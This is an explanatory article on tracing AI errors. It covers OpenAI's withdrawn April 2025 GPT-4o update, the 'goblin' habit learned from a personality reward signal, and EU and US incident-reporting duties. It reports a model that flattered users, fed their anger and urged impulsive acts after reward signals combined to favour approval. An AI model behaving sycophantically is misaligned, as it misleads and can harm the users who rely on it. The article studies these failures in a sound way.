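Twenty correct runs are convincing here because the original error rate was 60%. If the error had occurred in only 5% of runs, 20 correct runs would have a 36% chance of happening without any fix ($0.95^{20}$). The developer would need 59 correct runs in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

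Some errors have more than one cause. A model may invent a birthday because the date is missing from its data and because training rewarded guessing, in which case correcting either problem would remove the error. Other errors appear only when several changes combine, so changing one component at a time can miss them.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. A model that agrees too readily may also confirm a false belief without expressing doubt. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

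OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

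An invented example shows how separate tests can miss this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on signals that favour agreement, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the signals that favour agreement carry a share $w$ of the total weight, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.3w$$

which means $w$ is above 25%. Three changes that each shift 10% of the weight would pass if the developers tested them separately, because the honest answer still wins at 10%. Together they shift 30%, and training then favours flattery.

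OpenAI also tested the combined update. The standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was weak evidence because people often like being agreed with.

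The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress, not to block releases, and promised to treat hallucination as a reason to block a release.

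OpenAI is candid about the decisions, but its explanation of the cause is less conclusive. It calls that explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of models trained with and without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings and how much from the other changes.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

A year later, OpenAI traced a much less serious fault more thoroughly. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. A safety researcher had noticed the word and asked colleagues to include it in a check of the model's verbal habits.

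OpenAI began to investigate the habit seriously when it grew with GPT-5.4. The company found that it was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, a playful style that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for the Nerdy style asked for playful language, which could have fully explained the creature words. To check whether training also contributed, OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without those words. The reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, so the habit had apparently spread beyond the style that the signal was meant to reward.

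OpenAI thinks reused text helped the habit spread. Developers put some of a model's responses into later training data, and training on them teaches the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal, and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. OpenAI had to suppress the habit with an instruction in Codex, its programming tool. A developer who finds a fault should therefore check models already in training as well as the one that users complained about.

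The evidence here is stronger than in the account of GPT-4o because it includes a comparison of responses to the same task, although OpenAI has not reported retraining a model without the signal to confirm the cause. The habit was also easy to count because it consisted of a few unusual words. A learned habit of overstating drug doses would be much harder to trace this way, since no single word would reveal it.

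### Duties to monitor and report

OpenAI published both accounts voluntarily, but the law requires makers of medical devices to report serious incidents. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, they must also keep collecting evidence on a device after it goes on sale. They must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if it involves a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days if it seriously threatens public health. In the United States, manufacturers normally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that a device may have caused, or about a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. They have five working days when urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm.

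Software that only writes notes may fall outside these rules. In the KFF Health News article that HealthDay carried, Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the US hospital group MedStar Health, says there is no federal safeguard for vetting such software.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to monitor them in use and report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers usually have 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must report if there is a reasonable likelihood that the system was responsible, even if they haven't proved it. For medical devices, the Act requires a separate report only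 for breaches of fundamental rights, since the device rules already cover injuries.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general models have separately had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

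Invented citations in a lawyer's brief would usually not trigger these duties, because the Act's high-risk category for justice covers tools that courts use, not those that lawyers use. A law firm can still put similar terms in its contract with a supplier, including a deadline for reporting known faults and a right to the records needed to trace an error.

The Act also requires providers to investigate serious incidents. Until a provider has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, so an investigator may still be able to reproduce an error that nobody reported at the time.
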